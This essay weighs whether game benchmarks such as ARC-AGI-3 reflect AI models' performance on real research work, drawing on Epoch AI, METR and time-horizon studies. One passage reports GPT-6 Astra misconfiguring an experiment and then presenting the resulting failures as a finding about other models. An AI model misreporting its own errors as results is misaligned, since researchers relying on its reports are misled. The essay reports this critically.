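Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart report that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any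 task.

That result is less discouraging than it sounds, because removing tasks once models can do them makes the models more likely to fail all the remaining ones. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

The standard is also strict, because a score below 100% means a person would have to revise the work. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model had a 95% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only 36% of the time. ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit, and its baseline comes from members of the public playing a game for the first time. Epoch AI compares models with specialists who know the organisation and its work, so a model that beats first-time players at puzzles can still fall short of these specialists at research.

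GPT-6 Astra still made serious mistakes. In a pilot experiment, it set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

A game would probably have exposed such an error. If Astra predicts that a key will move a block left and the block moves right, the next frame shows that the prediction was wrong. Nothing in the pilot experiment revealed the error automatically, so Astra could find it only by choosing to check its own setup. People make this mistake too. OpenAI's complaint about the official ARC-AGI-3 harness was essentially that testers had mistaken a flaw in the setup for a limit of the model.

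METR found a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgement that a program cannot easily check.

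The autumn mismatch therefore shows that a model can play ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly and still be unable to do research reliably. The games may nevertheless measure some of the skills that research requires, such as exploring and revising ideas, while the model lacks others.

Time horizons can also overstate ability at real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% reliability with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The horizons estimated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived these estimates from the models' scores on a broad index instead of measuring them on METR's tasks, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But METR also finds that agents do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks the answer. Part of the gap between games and office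 work would therefore appear with any automatically scored test.

### How closely the scores moved together

GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol much more on ARC-AGI-3 than on some other tests. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, Astra closed about 60% of the gap between Sol's score and 100%. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, OpenAI reports a rise from 65.7% to 72.6%, which closes only 20% of the gap. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task there, down from 75 for Sol, so the score alone understates its improvement.

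The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a broader comparison by combining many benchmarks. Lee reports scores of 166 for Astra and 162 for Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The four-point difference could be substantial because the index is not a percentage. On software benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167, so a single overall score can hide differences between areas.

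Comparisons of two models cannot establish a correlation. Even the PokéAgent study, which found a rank correlation of 0.77 between Pokémon battle ratings and the closest other benchmark, covered only 16 models, so a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. The estimate is probably also too high, because choosing the best match out of 49 favours benchmarks that agreed by chance.

Even in a larger sample, a correlation between game scores and performance on other long tasks could mislead, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. If a developer separately trained each new model to be better at chess and at tax law, the two scores would rise together even if neither skill helped with the other. Researchers would need to check whether a model that is unusually good at games for its release date is also unusually good at other long tasks.

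ARC-AGI-3 scores are particularly hard to compare with results on other long tasks. In spring, nearly all scores were below 1%, and with the Provider Adapter the leading models now score between 97% and 100%. Small differences at either end are poor indicators of ability, so they would correlate weakly with any other measure. The Standard harness spreads the models out more and places Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, as Epoch AI's work tasks do, while the adapter reverses the order. The Standard harness's agreement with Epoch AI is weak evidence, because with only two models and opposite rankings, one harness had to agree.

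Time horizons are not an even scale either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes it hard to compare how fast horizons grow with how fast game scores rise.

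### Did earlier ARC tests signal what was coming?

The ARC Prize Foundation argues that scores on its earlier benchmarks revealed important changes in AI. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, even as developers made them larger, because they could not adapt to new puzzles. Scores rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. The paper calls ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark at the time to identify this change precisely. It treats progress on ARC-AGI-2 as confirmation of the reasoning ability that made coding agents useful, and dates these advances to between late 2024 and late 2025.

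The argument has some force for ARC-AGI-1. If larger models fail a test for five years and a new method then succeeds, the result is evidence of something about the method. But a high score did not always mean general reasoning. In 2024, a competition entry reached 53.5% on the private set by training further during the test, and the Tiny Recursive Model later did fairly well without any general training. A high score could therefore indicate a change in general-purpose models only if readers already knew that the system tested was general-purpose.

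The case for ARC-AGI-2 is weaker, partly because frontier models may have overfitted to it, as the paper suggests. If they did, some of their progress came from familiarity with the puzzles and is not evidence of a general advance in reasoning.

The acceleration also appeared in measurements other than ARC puzzles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR introduced the measure only in March 2025, so it could not have given an earlier warning.

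Coding agents were already completing day-long tasks when ARC-AGI-3 was released, so it did not signal their arrival. It may have signalled a later improvement in learning unfamiliar environments. The foundation could test this by publishing predictions before the results are known. For example, it could predict that models scoring above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 will learn an unfamiliar piece of business software faster than models scoring below 50%, when both have the same score on software benchmarks. Two successes identified afterwards, one of them doubtful, are too few to establish predictive power.

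### What the games leave out

ARC Prize says that ARC-AGI-3 has a tightly bounded format, deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and that it does not represent the complexity of the real world.

In a game without random events, one careful test can settle what a key does. If the key opened a door only seven times in ten, the player would have to repeat the test and judge whether a failure was bad luck or a wrong theory. Slay the Spire and NetHack include randomness, so success in them is some evidence that a model can cope with chance. But they too have fixed conditions for winning, whereas a researcher often has to decide which question is worth asking and may not know for months whether it was a good choice. An ARC-AGI-3 game changes only when the player moves, while real work also involves colleagues, incomplete records and circumstances that change as the worker is thinking.

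The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. In its September analysis of Astra, it said it was exploring how its next generation of benchmarks could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. It did not describe particular tasks. Open-ended tasks would be difficult to score because they have no winning screen and no standard number of human moves. METR had the same difficulty when it asked models to design evaluations, and relied on its own researchers to judge the results.
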